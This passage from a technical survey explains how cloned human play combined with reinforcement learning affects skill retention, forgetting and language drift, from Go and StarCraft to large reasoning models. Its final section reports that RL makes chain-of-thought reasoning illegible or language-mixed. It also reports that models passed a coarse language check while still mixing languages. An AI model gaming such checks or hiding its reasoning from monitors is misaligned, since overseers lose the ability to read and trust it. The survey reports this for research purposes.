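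The small number of training runs is a more serious limitation. The standard errors reflect luck in the test games, not differences between training runs, and DORA is the only seven-player agent for which Bakhtin and colleagues report a second run. A second HumanDNVI run would have been especially useful for testing whether a human start selects the convention. If it does, two runs from the same clone should be able to play together, and each should score close to 14.3% among six copies of the other. If they scored as badly as the two DORA agents did, the shared start would have failed to keep them in the same basin of attraction.

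## Go, StarCraft, NetHack and Minecraft: the clone when only the score counts

A cloned start gave Diplomacy agents both good moves and shared conventions, and their scores don't fully distinguish the effects of the two. Go and one-on-one StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games, and the learner plays alone in the NetHack and Minecraft experiments below, so it never has to match a partner's habits. If a cloned start helps in these games, it does so by making useful actions likely enough to try. If that benefit disappears during training, the learner has lost a skill rather than switched conventions.

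### AlphaGo's two policy networks

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began by cloning human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. The clone predicted the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions. They copied its parameters into a second network and trained that network by policy gradient against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The clone served only as initialisation, because this training included no penalty for departing from human play.

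The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the clone. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

AlphaGo itself does look ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest sum of an estimated value and a bonus

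$$u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P$ is the probability that a policy network gives the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.2 keeps a larger bonus than an untried move with a probability of 0.001 until the search has tried it 199 times. A policy network that all but rules out a good move can therefore hide it from the search.

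Although the clone was a much weaker player than the refined network, it guided the search better. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

Policy gradient can cause such narrowing even when nothing in the reward favours it. Suppose a clone gives two winning moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a losing move 0.2. Each winning move's logit rises in proportion to that move's own probability, so the gap between the two widens. By the time exact policy gradient has reduced the losing move to 1%, the odds between the winning moves have grown from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1. This doesn't reduce the player's chance of winning, but a search guided by the policy will explore the second move less often, which matters if the first has a flaw that only looking ahead would reveal.

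The refined network was more useful than the clone for judging positions. AlphaGo's value network, which predicts the winner from a position, learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the refined network played against itself. A value network based on the clone's play worked less well in the search, and one trained on human games memorised their results. The finished program therefore used the clone of human play to suggest moves and a value network trained on self-play to judge positions. HumanDNVI-NPU, the Diplomacy agent whose proposed moves came from a frozen clone of human play, later used a similar arrangement during training.

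### Go without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's neural network from random parameters. AlphaGo Zero chose every self-play move by tree search, which usually finds a stronger move than the network alone. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the winner, and the improved network guided later searches. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

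DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days reached 51.3%.

These last two figures are a useful baseline because neither network had seen a human game. With only the rules and the reward to learn from, both matched about half of the professionals' moves. An accuracy of 50% in Go is therefore no evidence that a system has kept anything from human data. The larger network, which trained for longer, agreed with people at least as often as the smaller one, so a system can become stronger without becoming less predictable from human play.

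During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five common joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play often. It later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. It learned surprisingly late to read ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

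Joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, don't depend on agreement between the players, though they look like conventions. Whether departing from one helps a player depends on how good the new move is, whatever the opponent expected. So AlphaGo Zero could drop human sequences without becoming any less able to play against people.

The larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which began as a clone of human play, by 89 games to 11. Both used the same learning algorithm and network design, but AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the position and judged positions partly by playing out quick simulated games. It is therefore unclear from the match whether the human start did harm, and Silver and colleagues describe no run that changed only the start.

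### What human replays added to AlphaStar

Self-play from scratch failed badly in StarCraft II, even though in principle the game shouldn't need human data either. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step and thousands of steps per game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a player that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft long before the player could learn to use them well.

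AlphaStar started as a clone of human play, trained first on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and then on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, it ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning then used human data in several ways. The learner started from the clone's parameters, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the clone. It also received a summary of the strategy in a randomly chosen human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings the player made. In some training games it earned extra reward for following that strategy, which encouraged it to keep practising openings it might otherwise have abandoned.

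Vinyals and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time in a smaller experiment that used one map, one pairing of sides and shorter training. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a larger gap between two players means a more one-sided match.

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Cloned start | 1,020 |
| Cloned start and KL penalty | 1,400 |
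| Cloned start, KL penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

An agent trained without human data was rated below the game's own "Very Easy" bot, an opponent meant for beginners. That bot has a rating of 418, and a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

Reinforcement learning from the cloned start added only 84 points to the clone's own rating. Adding the penalty for departing from the clone raised the rating by another 380. The cloned start made the game learnable, but most of the improvement came with the penalty. StarCraft has no partner to coordinate with, so the penalty can't have helped by preserving shared conventions. Vinyals and colleagues credit the human data with keeping the learner exploring a wide range of strategies. Without the penalty, the learner may also have been forgetting cloned skills, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

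The full system also trained some agents in its pool of opponents to find weaknesses in the main agents. It periodically reset these opponents to the clone's parameters so that they would look for new weaknesses. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Online commentators have suggested that AlphaStar also inherited StarCraft players' common habit of repeating a command many times when once would do. This remains conjecture, but it is plausible because a KL penalty preserves habits that don't affect the reward. The limit on AlphaStar's speed also counted only non-duplicate actions, so repeating a click would have used up none of its allowance. Comparing the share of redundant clicks in the clone's games with the share in the final agent's would test the idea.

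There is slightly better evidence that another human limitation survived. AlphaStar's interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to use this flexibility. Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to the human data, citing the judgement of a professional player who co-wrote the paper.

### Losing a skill before it is needed

AlphaStar's ratings don't show whether reinforcement learning destroys cloned skills. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a game into near states, which the learner meets from the start, and far states, which it reaches only by doing well in the near ones. Early updates come almost entirely from near states, so the learner can forget how to behave in far states before it reaches them.

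One form of the problem, the state coverage gap, occurs when the starting policy is good in far states but was never trained in near ones. Wołczyk and colleagues gave a simulated robot four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The starting policy could do only the last two. While the robot learned the first two, it forgot the last two and had to relearn them slowly. Its progress was almost indistinguishable from that of a robot trained from random parameters.

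The same thing happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player moves through a series of rooms. The starting policy had trained only from Room 7 onwards. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while the learner worked on the earlier rooms. It began to recover when the learner reached Room 7 after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.

The other form, the imperfect cloning gap, is more relevant to clones of human play. Here the clone has learned something about every part of the game but makes slightly more mistakes than the player it copied. Suppose an expert survives each level of a game with probability 0.95 and its clone with probability 0.7. The expert gets through ten levels in about 60% of games, and the clone in about 3%. The clone may be able to play level 11 well, but it will hardly ever get there during reinforcement learning, and it can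 lose that ability.

In NetHack, a game of exploring a randomly generated dungeon, the starting policy was a clone trained on 115 billion steps of play. It scored a little over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level of the dungeon. Plain reinforcement learning made the clone worse, and it didn't recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the clone, the score rose to more than 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network.

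This clone copied AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules, rather than people. The forgetting comes from shared parameters and unvisited states, so it can happen whether a clone copies a program or people. Its severity might still differ with human data, because they mix the habits of many players, while a program applies one set of rules throughout.

In the robot's wall-pushing task, partial forgetting was enough to make the policy fail. After 100,000 steps, the success rate had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. When the success rate later recovered, the policy had found a different way of doing the task and had not returned to its original action probabilities. Using a larger network did not prevent the forgetting, and having more near states made it worse.

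A different solution is harmless for a robot working alone, but it could be harmful in a game with conventions. While practising the opening, the learner could forget a convention that matters only late in the game. When it reaches the late game again, the other players are copies of it that have forgotten the convention too, and together they may settle on another. None of these experiments tests this, since none has partners.

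### Which states the penalty covers

A penalty towards the clone has to be measured in some set of states, and Wołczyk and colleagues compared two choices. With $\tau$ as the reference policy and $\pi_\theta$ as the learner, the corresponding losses are

$$L_{\text{visited}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right], \qquad L_{\text{stored}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

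The first is the usual KL penalty, computed on the states that the learner itself visits. It is also called kickstarting, after *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which a student network learns from reward while also imitating a teacher. The weight on imitation changes over time, so the student can rely on the teacher early in training and surpass it later.

The second loss is a form of replay, computed on a store $\mathcal{B}$ of states from the clone's training data. It keeps training the learner to match the clone's behaviour in those states, even when the learner's current games are far from them. Lerer and Peysakhovich's permanent cloning loss works in much the same way.

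In NetHack, the penalty on visited states gave the highest score, with replay second. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task, replay did best and the penalty on visited states failed completely. The reference policy had never trained in the near states in those two tasks, so its behaviour in them was arbitrary. The penalty pulled the learner towards that behaviour in the states where it needed to learn something new.

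Even in NetHack, the penalty on visited states did not preserve every skill. One branch of the dungeon contains Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Solving it earns no immediate points but unlocks equipment that helps much later in the game. Wołczyk and colleagues tested their agents in games that began where AutoAscend had first entered the puzzle. The agent with the penalty struggled to keep the skill because its early training games never reached Sokoban, so the penalty never applied there. The agent trained with replay kept the skill because it practised the solution from the start of training.

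Replay requires access to the old data and gives no direct protection in states outside that data. The lack of protection may be why replay came second in NetHack, where a learner that plays differently from AutoAscend soon reaches positions that AutoAscend didn't.

*Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) offers some support for this explanation. It compares ways of training a student network purely to copy a teacher. Students trained in states they reached themselves matched the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps as students trained in states the teacher reached. Training in the teacher's states was better only for matching the teacher in those same states. That may be what a system that plays with people needs, though, because human partners help steer the game into positions that people usually reach.

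Both methods also preserve mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that keeping the learner close to a poor original policy stops the learner from improving, and they say that how to distinguish useful behaviour from behaviour that should be discarded is an open problem. They tried elastic weight consolidation too, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most to the old policy. It requires no stored games during training, but replay performed better in every environment.

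### Human video as a start in Minecraft

Rewards are even sparser in Minecraft than in NetHack. To make a diamond tool, a player has to collect wood, craft simple tools, mine better materials and find diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make diamond tools using ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, acting 20 times a second. Skilled players can take more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make one.

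Many people post videos of their Minecraft games, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer the actions from the video, using a small set of games for which, according to OpenAI, contractors had supplied both. They used this network to label a huge collection of online video, then trained the starting policy by behavioural cloning on the labelled video. Reinforcement learning from that policy produced the first computer agents that could craft diamond tools, a task that Baker and colleagues describe as impossible to learn by reinforcement learning from scratch.

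A simple calculation suggests why. Breaking a tree trunk by hand means holding down a button for about three seconds, or 60 steps. An agent that pressed or released the button at random on each step would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts. The clone does it routinely because it learned to from human play.

Training started from the clone and also kept the agent close to it. *Learning to Play Minecraft with Video PreTraining*, a set of personal notes on the method, explains that a penalty on KL divergence from the frozen clone replaced the usual entropy reward. An entropy reward pushes the agent towards random keypresses, which are almost useless for exploring Minecraft, while the KL penalty pushes it towards things people do. According to the notes, the penalty was also meant to prevent forgetting.

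The success with diamond tools therefore reflects a cloned start and a penalty together, and does not show how far an agent would have got from the same start without the penalty. Wołczyk and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent could lose the later skills before it had any chance to use them, since mining for diamonds is a far state for an agent still learning to collect wood efficiently.

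### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Research on language models seems to show the opposite. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning with no KL penalty hardly damaged a model's earlier abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, which is the same kind of training as behavioural cloning but on examples of the new task, with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks that the models could already do before this training.

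When models did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that they could predict how much a model had forgotten from the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task. Forgetting increased with this divergence, whichever method had trained the model.

To test this, they trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind, so each image had several correct answers. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting there, and for 71% in the language models. They then worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the old network's behaviour. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement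 learning therefore came from staying close to the old behaviour, which supervised training can also do.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the clone it starts from because it learns from the model's own attempts. The clone in the earlier example gives two winning moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The closest policy that always wins keeps these 3-to-1 odds and plays the moves with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the clone. Supervised training on examples that always use the rarer move would end at a divergence of 1.61.

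Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of policy gradient finds the winning policy closest to the clone. Ordinary policy gradient on logits does not quite reach it, because it keeps strengthening its preference for the more common move, as in the Go example. Its divergence from the clone approaches 0.51, which is still much smaller than that of the supervised result.

The findings from NetHack and from language models are compatible because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised training and still cause too much. Shenfeld and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, while Wołczyk and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with and without protection against forgetting. The training data also differ. A language model can practise on any question in its training set from the start, but a NetHack player has to survive the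 early levels before it sees the later ones, so its data are much more skewed towards the early levels.

Replies in 2026 challenge the claim directly. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and reading financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

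| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning reduced accuracy about half as much as supervised training did, which agrees with the earlier finding, but a drop of 11 points is not negligible. The ordinary KL penalty made the drop smaller for this model, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes.

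They argue that the penalty is measured in the wrong place. Training applies it to questions from the current task, whereas forgetting is a change in how the model answers questions from earlier ones. They prove that if rewards on an old task vary by at most $B$ and answers are at most $H$ steps long, the change in average reward on that task is no more than

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

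where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per step, measured on the old task and in situations that the old policy reaches. A small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. It is the Sokoban problem again, with old tasks in place of unvisited levels. Their own method stores no old data. It finds the parameters that moved most while the model was learning earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Protecting the same number of parameters at random brought almost no benefit.

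Other replies question whether forgetting depends on the size of the change. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept its old abilities better than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, even though its outputs had moved further in KL divergence. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that had drifted by almost exactly the same amount on another measure of distance. The model trained on a teacher's corrections to its own attempts kept 95% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on fixed examples kept 83%.

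Theoretical work from the same year also finds that reinforcement learning has this advantage only under certain conditions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. Supervised training on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. Reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour, but in this analysis its training target explicitly includes that behaviour, as it does when there is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy of the original model that succeeds on the training task, while supervised training strengthens only those in its examples. It also reports an exception: a model trained on examples from a closely related teacher did better than the reinforcement-learning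 models on a test of unfamiliar science questions.

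## Language games: speakers trained on human text, then for reward

A word is a convention in Lewis's sense, because English speakers could have settled on another word for a child. Drift is unusually easy to see in language. Diplomacy researchers had to infer a change of convention from scores and support orders, but anyone who reads English can see the mistake when a system starts writing "punk" for "child".

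In most experiments on language drift, a speaker and a listener, both neural networks, first learn from human sentences. They then play a game in which the speaker knows something the listener needs, and both earn a reward if the listener acts correctly, whether or not the messages are in English. After training, researchers either replace the listener with a person or a network that never trained with the speaker, or compare the speaker's messages with what a person wrote in the same situation. These speakers start with a language that people already share, unlike the agents in the earlier speaker-listener experiment, which made up a code.

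### Harder bargaining, fewer deals

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) recorded 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A network cloned from these conversations wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues then trained it for reward against a frozen copy of itself, because the language drifted away from English when both negotiators were being trained. They also made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

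With these two safeguards, the negotiator's English remained fairly good. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The negotiator's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 points against the clone but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because fewer of its negotiations with people ended in a deal (67.3%, down from 76.5%). The best average against people, 5.2, came from a clone that had no reinforcement learning but simulated possible continuations of the conversation before choosing each message.

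The trained systems often repeated the same demand in different words. The clone tended to give in, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. The version that combined reinforcement learning with simulated conversations also sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the tactic came from the human data, where "I agree" usually came near the end of a negotiation and partners rarely went on bargaining after it. The phrase kept its dictionary meaning, but the negotiator used it in a way that people don't.

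### Grammar, meaning and use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained listener interprets a message and how a person would, and it can occur even when the message is grammatical and true.

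In their game, the speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and the listener must pick it out. The speaker is first trained to imitate human caption writers. The table gives success rates on difficult pairs of scenes, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human text | 98% | 50% |
| Clone | 77% | 78% |
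| Clone, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Clone, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen clone, with a learned choice among its sentences | 83% | 86% |

Starting from a clone, with no further restriction, was better than using no human text, but reward training still made the speaker harder for people to understand than the plain clone. One message from the reward-trained speaker repeated "camping" over and over. The speaker in the last row draws 20 sentences from the frozen clone and learns only which of them to send. HumanDNVI-NPU similarly drew its Diplomacy moves from a frozen network, and in both cases the restriction improved results with human-like partners.

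To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker send only captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only the choice of caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still chose correctly. Training had apparently given the caption a further meaning for the two networks that its words don't express. The four-point drop among people could partly be chance, but the listener went from four points behind people to eight points ahead.

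### A translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game that let them measure drift at every message. One network translates a French picture caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both networks first learned translation from transcripts of talks. They then trained together on captions, with a reward based on the probability the second network gave to the correct German translation. This training did not use the human English translations of the captions, so Lee and colleagues could check the first network's English against them.

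The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Higher is better.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward plus language model | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Reward plus language model and pictures | 24.8 | 28.1 |

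With reward alone, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. The messages lost small words such as "to" and repeated others, as in "table table table". In one run, the speaker began to use "punk" to mean "child", which it never meant in the training data. It did so in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child", and the second network correctly wrote the German word for child.

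The language-model reward favours messages that are probable as English. It restored much of the grammar, but some words still changed meaning. Visual grounding adds a reward when a separate network can match the message to the picture that the caption describes. Lee and colleagues found no word swaps like "punk" when they used both rewards. This combination also produced the best German, so keeping the messages close to English did not hurt task performance.

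### What a KL penalty can detect

Whether a KL penalty detects a change depends on the input to its reference policy. If the reference is a general language model, it assigns a probability to a sentence but is not given what the sentence is meant to describe. Repeated or missing words make a message improbable, so the penalty discourages structural drift. It discourages semantic drift much less, because "a punk sits on a rock" is good English whether or not the picture shows a child.

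A cloned speaker that receives the same input as the learner is a better reference. If the clone, given the French word for child, writes "punk" with probability 0.0001, a learner that always writes it has a divergence of about 9.2 from the clone at that word. Lazaridou and colleagues reduced both structural and semantic drift, on their automatic measures, by penalising departures from their captioning clone.

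Neither reference reliably prevents pragmatic drift. If the clone would choose equally often among five true captions, a speaker that always sends the same one incurs a penalty of only log 5, or about 1.6, for the whole sentence. A penalty on the speaker also doesn't stop the listener from changing how it interprets captions. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the penalised speaker with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, success with people rose from 69% to 75%. Keeping the listener fixed is therefore part of the remedy for pragmatic drift.

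A badly chosen penalty can even do harm. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, added a KL penalty towards a general model of English captions in the same translation game. Both the German and the English were worse than with no penalty. They blame the term in the KL penalty that rewards variety, and removing it helped. The same term had made simulated traffic more realistic. People vary in how they drive, but random variation in a translation is usually an error.

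### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues propose a way to limit drift without returning to human data after the start. Their method, seeded iterated learning, repeats this cycle:

1. Copy the current pair of networks, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a while, during which their language may drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many training examples.
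4. Train the student speaker briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Let the student listener adapt to the new student speaker, which stays fixed during this step.

In the translation game, each cycle had 4,000 steps of task training but only 200 of imitation. A short period of imitation should pass on regular patterns more easily than the teacher's odd new habits. The results support this idea, since the student usually wrote more probable English than its teacher.

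The main alternative, supervised self-play, keeps a weighted cloning loss throughout training, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did. The table again shows BLEU scores. Training in these experiments passed the German translator's error back through the English words rather than using a policy gradient, but drift still appeared.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 |
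| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German with no loss of English, although supervised self-play came close at a weight of 1. BLEU probably exaggerates the drift in the second row, because it penalises padding such as strings of full stops. Capping message length reduced the fall in the English score from 15 points to 6. Still, 22 human judges clearly preferred the other methods' English to the drifted English, but showed no clear preference between seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play.

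Lu and colleagues also stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training. Each time, the English soon began to deteriorate sharply while the German kept improving. Starting ordinary training with good English was therefore not enough to preserve it.

In the matching game, a good start was enough, because the players lose reward while switching from one convention to the other. A language may lack this barrier because it has many spare words. A listener can learn that "punk" also means child while "child" still works, and the speaker can then change words without losing reward.

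In the follow-up paper *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that supervised self-play can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning ends up predicting human text less well. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Supervision before, after or between rounds of self-play

If human data are limited, it also matters when training uses them. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared several ways of ordering supervised training and self-play in two games. In one, a speaker names the six properties of an object in an artificial language, and the listener reconstructs the object. In the other, the listener uses an English description to pick one picture out of ten. For both games, they tested how well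 the listener did on unseen examples with an expert speaker of the target language.

Supervision before self-play worked better than supervision after it in both games. Lowe and colleagues found part of the reason in a version with ten words and ten meanings. Suppose self-play has produced a code in which word 3 means red and word 7 means blue, but in the target language word 3 means blue. A human example corrects word 3, but nothing corrects word 7. Both words now mean blue, and no word means red. If supervision comes first, self-play starts from a few correct words and tends to give the remaining words different meanings, because the task requires words to have distinct meanings.

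Starting with supervision also worked better when Lowe and colleagues gave the alternative a large advantage. They built 50 artificial languages with exactly the same structure as the target language and trained a network on those before showing it any examples of the target. That network still needed three times as many examples as one trained on the combined behaviour of 50 pairs that had begun with supervision.

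In the picture game, though, switching once from supervision to self-play worked much worse than starting with supervision and then alternating the two. Each round of self-play usually reduced accuracy with the expert, and the next supervised round more than made up the loss. Freezing the speaker for part of the training helped a little more. The differences among the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold in other games.

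### Reasoning text in large language models

These early experiments used small networks and simple tasks. Large language models are now trained in a similar sequence on a much larger scale. They first learn to predict human text, and are then rewarded through reinforcement learning for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can change freely.

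*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models of this kind from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero went straight from training on general text to reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, but it still needed an extra language-consistency reward to prevent mixing. This reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.

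In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, consistency gradually declined without the extra reward and remained stable with it. The reward had little effect on mathematics scores and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek also used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. A moving reference can slow drift, but it doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves from its starting point.

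Other researchers found a clearer drop in performance when models were kept to one language. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning in Chinese or German stopped reasoning in those languages altogether (0.0% consistency). Rewarding consistency raised the German figure to as much as 99.9% but reduced performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning as the main trigger for mixing English and Chinese, and reports that forcing a model to use one language lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems.

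A consistency reward can also fail to keep a model's reasoning in the required language. According to *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), models trained with a coarse language detector often reasoned partly in Chinese and English while including enough of the required language to pass the check.

Evidence on how readable current models' reasoning is remains mixed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models, found that R1 and R1-Zero often produced nonsensical reasoning followed by coherent answers, while Claude models' reasoning was more readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning, and several leading models scored well. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility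 of Reasoning Models* tested whether weaker models could finish a task from part of a stronger model's reasoning, and found that the best-performing of 12 models were among the least helpful.

Reasoning can also remain fluent but stop matching the answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) tests a model that reasons about which object in a picture is relevant and then draws a box around it. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model drew the correct box but named the wrong kind of object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. The increase is small, but the model had already had supervised training on examples of reasoning.

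Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the model's KL divergence from human language, averaged over questions, and prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on it. Supervised training does set a limit, because the model must keep assigning reasonable probability to a fixed collection of text. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training when a task required behaviour that the original model could not produce. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different ways of writing.

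Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so this is weaker evidence of a conflict between performance and readability than it sounds. If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a model that copies their reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37. At 99.9999%, the drift is 1.06, although the reasoning is still identical. They acknowledge that the theorem does not establish how much drift a practical level of performance requires.

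### Where the comparison with two-player games breaks down

In a language game, the speaker fails if its partner cannot follow the message. With a chain of thought, the same network writes the text and uses it to produce the answer, so no partner has to understand it. A person who later checks the reasoning takes no part in the training. Readable English is then more like a preference between two equally good options than a convention both sides need, and the reward does nothing to preserve it.

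The alternatives may not be equally good, either. If mixing languages helps a model solve problems, the change is partly a gain in skill, not just a switch of convention. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* shows that a model can come to favour one language even when the reward doesn't depend on language. A model that began with a mixture of English and Chinese reasoning shifted towards Chinese on two kinds of question, although it was rewarded only for correct answers to one kind.

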